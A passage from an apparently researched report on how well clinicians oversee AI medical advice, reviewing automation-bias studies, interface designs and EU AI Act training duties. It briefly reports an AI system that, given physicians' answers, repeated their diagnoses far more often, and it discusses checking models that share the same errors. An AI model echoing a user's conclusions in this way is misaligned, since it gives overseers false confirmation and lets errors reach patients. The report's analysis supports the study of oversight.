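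Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given partly faulty advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given faulty advice.

These averages understate the harm from the planted errors, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the second group found the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never saw the error. As Sánchez points out, everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

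An earlier experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to the standard categories for suspicion of cancer. Each image came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

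Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the system's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A missing prompt can also mislead clinicians. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers spent less time looking at these cancers when the AI had not marked them. A catch rate measured at a confirmation step would not include such errors.

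Clinicians might make many of the same mistakes if the advice came from a confident colleague instead of the agent. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

### Studies in which clinicians relied less on the AI

Dermatologists were much less willing to change their answers. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant. They marked each judgment on a slider between the two answers, saw the AI's answer, and could then move the slider. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the images.

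When dermatologists were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time.

This looks like good protection against automation bias, but the catch rate was still low. In the published counts, the AI was wrong in 1,115 judgements, and the dermatologists ended with the right answer in 490 of them (44%). Before seeing the AI's answer, they had been right in 51% of the same cases. The wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by seven percentage points, but most of the errors they missed were ones they would have made on their own, which a reminder about automation bias can't prevent.

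The dermatologists also ended with the wrong answer in 1,251 of the 4,237 judgements where the AI was right, a wrongful-change rate of 30%. Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong, which inflates this figure somewhat.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, October 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short invented cases with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). The 16% includes some cases in which a participant ran out of time and gave no answer, and it falls to 13% without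 them.

Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, participants trusted the wrong ones less, rating them about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale after adjustment for factors such as case difficulty. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. This is a group average, so it doesn't prove that any one nurse recognised an error and let it through. But a hospital can't treat a survey showing that its staff are sceptical as evidence that they reject bad proposals.

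The study's participants also had an advantage over ward doctors, because after every case they learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points for their decision. They could therefore see that the AI was wrong about half the time.

These results allow a rough comparison, with each study's own rates put into the break-even formula.

| Study | Share of outputs that were wrong | Catch rate | Wrongful-change rate | Error rate above which review helps, if all errors are equally harmful |
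|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, drafted messages | 22% | 33% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 30% | 20% to 46%, by experience | 18% to 20% | 28% to 51% |
| Küper and colleagues, skin lesions | 21% | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| Choudhury and colleagues, short cases | 52% | 50% | 16% | 25% |

For the mammograms, the table counts an error as caught only if the radiologist's final category was correct. It may therefore leave out some radiologists who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong category.

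A reviewer who rejected outputs at random would have equal catch and wrongful-change rates. The inexperienced radiologists came close to this, with both rates at about 20%. The dermatologists relied little on the AI, but they were worse than the mostly nursing group at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Low reliance on a system is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, though the tasks differ too much to rank the professions.

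### Why the results differ

The variation is probably due in part to how easy the AI's output is to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most in tasks such as finding polyps during a colonoscopy, where the software marks a spot and the doctor can easily inspect it. A doctor checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose has to repeat much of the diagnostic work. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

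Clinical notes offer some support. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into notes, cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who took part in the conversation knows what the note should contain, so they can spot a wrong word fairly easily. The review warns that omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page looks wrong, which was the difficulty with the child in Biro's study. But at least 13 of the 20 doctors in Biro's study also missed a misspelt drug name, so readers who skim can miss easy errors too.

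Expertise at least helps clinicians recognise errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians assessed children's records with and without software that suggested whether the child had autism. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in training never reached the right diagnosis, while fully trained ones did in 67% of cases. Only about ten decisions involved wrong suggestions, so these percentages could easily have been very different. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

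More experienced dermatologists were also less likely to accept the AI's correct advice, and the experts in Leroy's study did slightly worse than the trainees when the suggestions were correct (56% versus 69%). An experienced ward doctor might catch more of the agent's wrong doses but also reject more of its correct ones.

How often a system makes errors affects how much clinicians trust it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays to 94 radiographers and radiography students with feedback from an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Their trust in the AI fell during the study. Biro and colleagues suspected the opposite effect in their own results, where most of the drafts were fine and the doctors may therefore have stopped looking for errors. If so, doctors would catch a smaller share of errors as the agent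 improved, when the formula already makes review less worthwhile.

When clinicians see the AI's answer may matter too. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, while Choudhury's participants saw the case and the recommendation together. None of these studies varied that timing, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the studies.

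### What simulated tests can and cannot measure

Between a fifth and a half of the outputs in these studies were wrong, a far higher error rate than a product on sale should have. The studies used such high rates because a realistic one would require thousands of cases. Participants who meet an error every few minutes and know that researchers are watching may become more alert than they would be at work, so their catch rates could be higher than they would be there.

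Other features of a simulation have the opposite effect, making participants less likely to catch errors than they would be at work. No real patient is harmed if a participant clicks too fast. A vignette (a short written case) also contains only the information its writer included. A ward doctor who doubts the recorded weight can have a nurse weigh the patient, or ask a pharmacist whether the dose looks odd, but a participant has to accept or reject the proposal with the information on the screen.

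These studies also often lack time pressure. Physicians in Qazi's study had more than 12 minutes per case. Half of the participants in Choudhury's study had 45 seconds, which is closer to conditions at a busy confirmation step, but they also saw a different set of cases, so the study can't isolate the effect of the time limit.

These percentages are imprecise because the samples are small. Five of Biro's 20 doctors caught the dangerous error about the child, so the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 50%. Recruiting more doctors would narrow this range, but the study tested only four errors, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot. The participants in Choudhury's study came from an online survey panel, and nobody checked their professional credentials.

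These studies are good evidence that many errors get through even when a qualified person must approve the output, but they don't reliably show how many would get through on a particular ward. A hospital can learn that only by testing its own staff with the product it intends to use.

### Testing compliance with the oversight rules

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two approaches, one of which is a checklist. A checklist for Article 14 might include whether the overseer has had adequate training and knows that people tend to overtrust AI. All 44 physicians in Qazi's trial would probably have met both requirements, yet those who received the planted errors still did worse than the others.

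An experiment tests directly whether overseers notice errors and can compare two ways of arranging oversight, such as two kinds of on-screen explanation. The paper suggests combining the approaches by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result.

The objections are mostly practical. Experiments need people who know how to design them, and results from one hospital may not hold in another. Nobody has settled whether a provider must repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Without concrete standards, though, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if an auditor accepts a justification the company wrote afterwards. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias may settle some of these questions.

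For the anticoagulant agent, a reasonable test would use ordinary ward doctors and a copy of the record system filled with invented patients. The wrong proposals should reproduce mistakes the agent made during development, such as relying on an old weight or missing signs of dehydration. The test should also include a few patients who need a new dose that the agent fails to propose, to see whether the doctors notice.

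Measuring a catch rate of around 90% to within five percentage points requires about 140 wrong proposals. At its real error rate of 4%, the agent would have to make some 3,500 proposals to produce that many. A ward that receives four proposals a week would need 17 years to collect them, so such tests rely on seeded errors. Measuring a wrongful-change rate of around 2% to within one percentage point requires roughly another 750 correct proposals.

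Thirty doctors who each reviewed 30 proposals, about five of them wrong, could provide both numbers. At 90 seconds per proposal, each doctor would need 45 minutes. The test would actually have to be somewhat larger, because one doctor's decisions are more alike than those of different doctors. The effort still seems modest for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, particularly if the provider runs the test once per major version and each hospital repeats a shorter form of it.

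The test has to report both rates, because otherwise a provider could pass by making doctors refuse nearly every proposal. With both rates, an estimate of the agent's error rate and a judgement about relative harm, a regulator could assess whether review lowers the total harm. That is a low bar, and a stricter one would limit the number of wrong doses that still reach patients each year, which also depends on how many proposals the agent makes.

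### Clinician plus AI against AI alone

The break-even formula implies that a doctor's review can make an accurate system's results worse. Several comparisons between clinicians using AI and AI alone also suggest this.

The best-known early result comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, with instructions that the researchers had carefully refined, scored 92%. GPT-4 is now long out of date, but the finding still matters because the physicians gained almost nothing from using a model that scored higher on its own. The trial didn't measure why they gained so little.

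The dermatologists were less accurate with the AI's advice than the AI was alone. Their final answers were right 65% of the time, one percentage point more than before they saw the advice, while the AI was right 79% of the time. Küper and colleagues had set the AI's accuracy in advance, so the comparison shows how the dermatologists used advice but doesn't measure the quality of a real product.

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that keeping a doctor in the loop to correct errors will probably worsen care once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI improved results where people alone outperformed AI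 alone, and worsened them where AI alone did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

This is roughly what the formula predicts. As a system's error rate falls, clinicians have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly override. Emanuel and his co-authors blame distrust of algorithms, which is strongest among highly trained experts, and the skill loss that relying on AI may cause. Sánchez's search found one direct study of skill loss, from four Polish endoscopy centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced endoscopists found adenomas (polyps that can become cancer) in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the drop. If the loss is real, catch rates measured today will overstate how well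 the same doctors can catch errors in five years.

The argument has weak points, some of which the essay acknowledges. Most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and in one of the comparisons the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the four authors also have a financial interest: Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in it and in OpenAI. Accuracy scores also give every error the same weight, so a doctor who introduces ten harmless errors and stops one fatal dose lowers the score, even though the doctor's review may still be worthwhile.

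The essay's most relevant example for dosing is a 2023 randomised trial in patients with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is good evidence that software can adjust doses quickly. But the trial didn't test the same AI with a doctor approving each change, so it can't show whether approval would have improved or worsened the results.

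Results were much better in the largest trial of clinicians working with AI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readings, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI than without it, so the lighter workload doesn't seem to have come from careless reading. No group in the trial relied on AI alone, so it is unclear how much the radiologists added to the AI.

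An average error rate also hides days when errors are much more common. At an error rate of 1%, the doctors in the worked example raise the number of errors from 10 to 25 per 1,000 proposals, so a hospital might reasonably want to stop reviewing every dose. But if the laboratory changed its units and half of the proposals became wrong, the same doctors would prevent about 240 errors per 1,000. A hospital that dropped case-by-case review would need another way to detect such a rise in errors quickly.

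## Interface designs meant to make clinicians check

Researchers have tried several ways of getting clinicians to check AI output, including warnings, explanations, and screens that ask for the clinician's own answer first. Some designs raised accuracy in experiments, but none has worked reliably across studies, and a few seem to make wrong advice more convincing. The designs can also take time or lead clinicians to reject good advice, and many of the studies don't measure these effects.

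### Warning cues and confidence displays

The simplest design is a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. The notice is the same for right and wrong outputs, so it doesn't help a doctor decide which ones to check. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even when told the system was unreliable.

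A warning about a particular output gives the doctor more information. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

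The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. The first cue, at the top, showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to give physicians realistic expectations before they read the advice. The second, below it, rated that particular recommendation with a number and a traffic light, using the average from three language models of different families.

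According to the trial's registration, which Tundra Space reproduces under the same title, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it reached the benchmark but not 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark were 90%, for example, an average of 85% would show red and 95% orange. Even a green light came with a standard caution.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small or large.

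Everyone in that group saw both cues, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light probably contributed more, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case and couldn't help physicians tell which recommendations were wrong. But the coloured light might have helped just by making physicians slow down. Separating these effects would require testing each cue alone, and perhaps adding a group whose lights changed colour at random.

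The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases, so they don't show how much physicians gained by catching errors, or whether a red or orange light made them reject some good advice. The score doesn't count the time they spent on the extra information.

### When the checking models make the same mistake

A traffic light of this kind works only if the checking models flag the first model's errors. Suppose three models check the anticoagulant agent, and each passes 20% of the wrong doses. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of wrong doses (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) pass all three checks and get a green light.

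Now suppose that 16 of the 40 wrong doses in 1,000 proposals come from an outdated weight in the patient's record. All three models use the same record and do the same calculation, so they get the same dose as the agent. All 16 wrong doses get a green light, and the doctor may check them less carefully than she would have without it.

Using models from different families helps when one model reasons badly, but not when they all receive the same bad data. They may also have learned the same outdated medical advice. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* lists correlated errors and a model's bias towards its own output among the risks of having one AI system evaluate another.

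Qazi and colleagues' trial may overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers planted the errors and the checking models had no particular reason to make the same ones. A hospital would learn more by testing the light on mistakes its own agent has made. For catching an out-of-date patient weight, a fixed rule that checks the date is more reliable than three more models and costs less to run.

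### A traffic light in Kenyan clinics

A trial in Kenya tested a traffic-light display with real patients, although in this case the AI checked the clinician's work. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. For about half of them, chosen at random, a language model read what they entered in the record and showed green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool across 39,849 visits, describes red as requiring review.

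A panel of family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decision justified in only 28.4%.

This result is discouraging for warning lights because false alarms don't explain it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) recommends careful thresholds and tiered notifications to limit alert fatigue. The Kenyan tool already had tiers, and the panel rated only about 4% of the red-alert advice as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree.

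The panel was still more likely to rate diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate when officers had the tool, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial compared the whole tool with no tool, so it can't show what the colours added to the written advice.

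### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let a doctor see when the AI has reached its answer for a bad reason. In 2023, researchers from the University of Michigan tested this on hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, some of whom received advice from deliberately biased models. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reports that image-based explanations did not meaningfully reduce the harm from the biased advice.

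Newer studies are more favourable, but their results depend on the kind of explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

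Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above those without AI and 7.2 points above those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice don't support that very well. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time, and those who saw only the diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct answers. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant in the cases where every format was equally right or wrong.

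The list of five diagnoses did worse. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes doctors less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it, even though it looks as if it should encourage them to consider alternatives. Both longer formats also had about three times as many words as the bare diagnosis.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, had a larger effect on errors in a study of six breast radiologists in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw the advice before deciding followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

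The study had only six readers, and each read the same images first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart, but some of the improvement could still have come from practice. If the researchers altered only the recommendations, the heatmaps still showed the original analysis, and the mismatch may have revealed the error, whereas a real error would usually affect both the recommendation and the heatmap.

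*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites another study in which similar maps made radiologists working with AI 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. Other designs show evidence for and against a diagnosis, or similar past cases. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports better accuracy with each, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

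Ease of checking may explain some of these differences too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A heatmap probably meets that condition more often than three paragraphs of fluent reasoning, which a busy doctor may judge by how sensible they sound.

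Physicians notice some bad reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected a model's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts, and they ranked its answer first in only one of those cases. But an AI can also reach a wrong dose by reasoning correctly from an outdated patient weight.

### Links to sources

A link to a guideline or textbook lets the doctor check the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology, who answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

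Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The links were also informative, since the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found at least one supporting source, compared with 65.8% of the others.

Wrong AI answers misled physicians mainly when a source seemed to support them. When physicians were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they found no source supporting the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported it.

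These numbers are small, and every physician saw the links, so the study can't show that the links caused the change. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible, which would make physicians more likely both to accept them and to see support for them in the source. Still, a real source can easily make a wrong answer seem more credible. If the anticoagulant agent linked to the dosing guideline, the doctor would find that the guideline does recommend a lower dose at the kidney function the agent calculated. She would need a link to the weight to discover that the calculation was wrong.

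### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A doctor who has worked out her own dose can compare it with the agent's. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, making people commit to an answer first or withholding information reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. The results from medicine are weaker.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first averaged 85%. Those who saw it second averaged 75% beforehand and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect treatment, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

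The trial doesn't rule out judgement-first designs as protection against errors. The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians and the researchers planted no errors, so its advice was usually worth following. But the order also made little difference in the Milan study, where researchers deliberately made some of the advice wrong. Without heatmaps, radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations when they saw the AI's advice first, and wrongly revised their own reading in 33.9% of such cases when they saw it second.

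*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. Three ways of forcing participants to think failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, and worked especially badly for those who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make doctors stubborn. The dermatologists in Küper's study answered first and accepted only 10% of the AI's valid corrections. Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first but accepted 64%, so the order alone doesn't determine how stubborn doctors are.

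The extra time was modest for long diagnostic cases. In the study by Everett and colleagues, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered before the AI and 631 when the AI answered first, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An extra 30 seconds per confirmation would hardly matter for four anticoagulant proposals a week, but it would add 75 minutes of work a day for 150 daily proposals.

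The AI should give its answer before it receives the doctor's. Everett and colleagues' system had instructions to analyse each case independently, but when it received the physician's answers along with the case, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In the group where it worked without those answers, the figure was 3%. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistake, the doctor could easily take that as confirmation.

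### Required reasons

A screen can also prompt the doctor to state why she accepts a proposal. A reason such as "weight checked today, kidney function still falling" is hard to write honestly without looking at the chart. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists stated reasons among the measures that reduced overreliance in earlier research, but adds that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

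There is little clinical evidence for requiring clinicians to give reasons. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a prototype that had ophthalmologists make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, consider the opposite conclusion, and enter a required justification. The study explored what ophthalmologists thought of these steps, and its title suggests the obvious objection that they take too much time.

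A doctor who can choose a reason from a menu will soon learn which option is quickest. Free text is harder to fake but slower, and at ten seconds per proposal it would add 25 minutes a day on the ward with 150 proposals. The rule also has to require a reason for both approvals and rejections, because otherwise a tired doctor has an incentive to choose whichever decision doesn't need one.

Honest reasons can still be informative. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their mammogram category after seeing AI output sometimes said it had shown them something they had missed, and sometimes said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI. A ward doctor who writes "agree with AI" is also giving trust as the reason, so a colleague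 may want to recheck the order.

### A second reader

A second reader can be a person or another AI system. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested an AI reader with 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye. The physicians looked for a pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung that can make it collapse) on 20 chest X-rays. After giving their own reading, they saw the AI's and said whether they would order a CT scan.

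Physicians had missed a subtle pneumothorax 339 times, and in 211 of those cases (62%) they chose a CT scan after the AI flagged it. The share who wanted a scan for patients without a pneumothorax rose by 5.7 percentage points. But every AI output in the study was correct, so the study didn't test whether physicians would resist wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) warns that a plausible second opinion can also change a physician's decision for the worse.

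For the anticoagulant agent, the second reader could be a pharmacist. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposals, 40 of them wrong, suppose the pharmacist performs like the doctor, catching half of the wrong doses he sees and rejecting 2% of the right ones. If either can reject a proposal, the result is:

| Reviewers | Wrong doses that pass | Right doses rejected | Review time at 90 seconds each |
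|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor only | 20 | 19 | 25 hours |
| Doctor, then pharmacist | 10 | 38 | 49 hours |

The second reader halves the number of wrong doses but doubles the number of wrongful rejections. This is worthwhile if a wrong dose does ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. Sending disagreements back to the doctor would probably reverse some of the wrongful rejections, but it would take more time.

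The calculation assumes that the pharmacist's mistakes are independent of the doctor's. If the pharmacist sees that the doctor has already approved the dose, he may assume she checked it, so he should see the patient's data before he sees her decision. If both rely on the same outdated patient weight, neither will catch the error. A pharmacist who reads the whole drug chart could also notice a dose that needs changing but that the agent never flagged.

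### Two screens for the anticoagulant dose

Suppose the 78-year-old woman's recorded weight is 72 kg, from an admission two years ago. A common formula estimates a woman's kidney function in millilitres per minute, from her weight in kilograms and the level of creatinine, a waste product, in her blood:

*kidney function = (140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine)*

With a creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre, the estimate is 44. The hospital's rule is to lower the dose of this drug when the estimate is below 50, so the agent proposes a lower dose. But the patient now weighs 86 kg, which gives an estimate of 52, so she should stay on her current dose. A rule that checks the age of the recorded weight would have stopped this proposal before it reached the doctor, but this hospital hasn't written one.

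The weak screen shows her name, the new dose, "kidney function 44", "AI confidence 92%" and a link to the dosing guideline. "Approve" is already selected. The doctor could click the link, find that the guideline recommends this dose, and approve the error.

The better screen shows the current and proposed doses side by side, with the last three creatinine results. An orange warning beside the weight reads "recorded two years ago" and links to the original entry. A line below the calculation reads "If she weighs 82 kg or more, keep the current dose." The doctor now knows to check the weight and can ask a nurse to weigh the patient. She can approve, change, reject or postpone the order, and no option is preselected.

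| Difference in the better screen | Support for it |
|---|---|
| A warning about this patient's weight replaces a general confidence score | Some: Qazi and colleagues' cues improved reasoning, but the trial tested two together and neither concerned old data |
| The calculation shows the weight at which the answer changes | Indirect: explanations help more when they make checking easy, but the studies here didn't test this kind |
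| A link to the weight entry accompanies the guideline | Plausible: Chanda and colleagues' results show the risk of apparent support, but they didn't test links to patient data |
| Nothing is selected in advance, and the doctor can postpone | Plausible: it prevents accidental approvals and gives her time to have the patient weighed |

The hospital could also have the doctor enter her own dose before she sees the agent's. The evidence for this is mixed, and she might calculate her dose from the same outdated weight. Another option is to add a pharmacist's review, which should catch more errors if the pharmacist checks independently, but the studies here didn't test a pharmacist in that role.

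A hospital could compare the two screens by randomly assigning doctors to one or the other in a test copy of the record system. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, it would need at least 90 wrong proposals per screen, or 18 doctors per screen if each saw five. The test should also record how long doctors spend on each proposal and how many correct doses they reject, since the orange warning will sometimes appear beside an old weight that is still right.

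## Training staff on the system's limits

Even a good screen can't show a doctor everything about how an AI system fails, so hospitals also have to train the people who check its output. EU law already requires some training, and from August 2028 it will require more for people who oversee AI medical devices. There is little direct evidence that training helps clinicians catch more errors, and one study suggests that clinicians' skills may fade once software does part of the work.

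### Article 4 before and after the Omnibus

Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy, which is the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The original version, quoted in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The new text adds that they don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

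The European Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had wanted to go further by removing the direct duty and having only the Commission and the member states encourage AI literacy. Parliament rejected this, and the final wording closely follows Parliament's version.

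Article 4 covers all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. A hospital therefore has to support doctors who use a note-taking tool or a general chatbot, as well as those who use the anticoagulant agent. The duty also covers people who work on the hospital's behalf, such as agency doctors. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, expects organisations to document their training and awareness programmes, but not to certify each person's competence.

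The most detailed official advice is the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a 2025 set of questions and answers. It predates the amendment, so its references to a "sufficient level" are out of date, but much of its practical advice still makes sense. It warns that just asking staff to read a system's instructions may be ineffective and insufficient. Organisations need no certificate and can keep an internal record of their training. National authorities enforce Article 4, and the Commission thinks a penalty is more likely if poor training led to an incident.

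The amended article also requires the AI Board, which brings together the member states, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy. Member states presented their work on literacy at the board's meeting on 18 November 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not mention the board adopting any recommendations.

### What Article 26(2) adds

Article 26(2) is narrower and stricter than Article 4, which requires the hospital only to take suitable measures. Under Article 26(2), the particular people the hospital chooses to oversee a high-risk system must actually have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

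A hospital that gives all its doctors an online course about AI has probably complied with Article 4, even if some of them learned little. But it would probably breach Article 26(2), once that duty applies, if it let a doctor approve anticoagulant doses when she didn't know that the agent may use a patient's old weight.

The Commission supports this reading in its answers. It says the person in the loop needs skills suited to the system in use, and that deployers of high-risk systems can't rely on the instructions alone. But neither the Act nor the answers specify a number of training hours, a syllabus or an exam.

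IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that organisations often assume an organisational chart proves compliance. A chart can show who has authority to refuse a dose, but to show training, the hospital would need to record who practised on which version of the agent and how well they performed. It could also use that record to decide who receives the agent's proposals, so that a new locum doesn't become the overseer just by being on duty.

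### What a clinician needs to know about a particular system

An intensive care simulation gives some support for teaching staff about the specific system they will use. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians received treatment advice from an AI, some of it unsafe. They stopped unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but they didn't stop all of the unsafe advice. Comments from a bedside colleague persuaded a minority to follow an unsafe recommendation.

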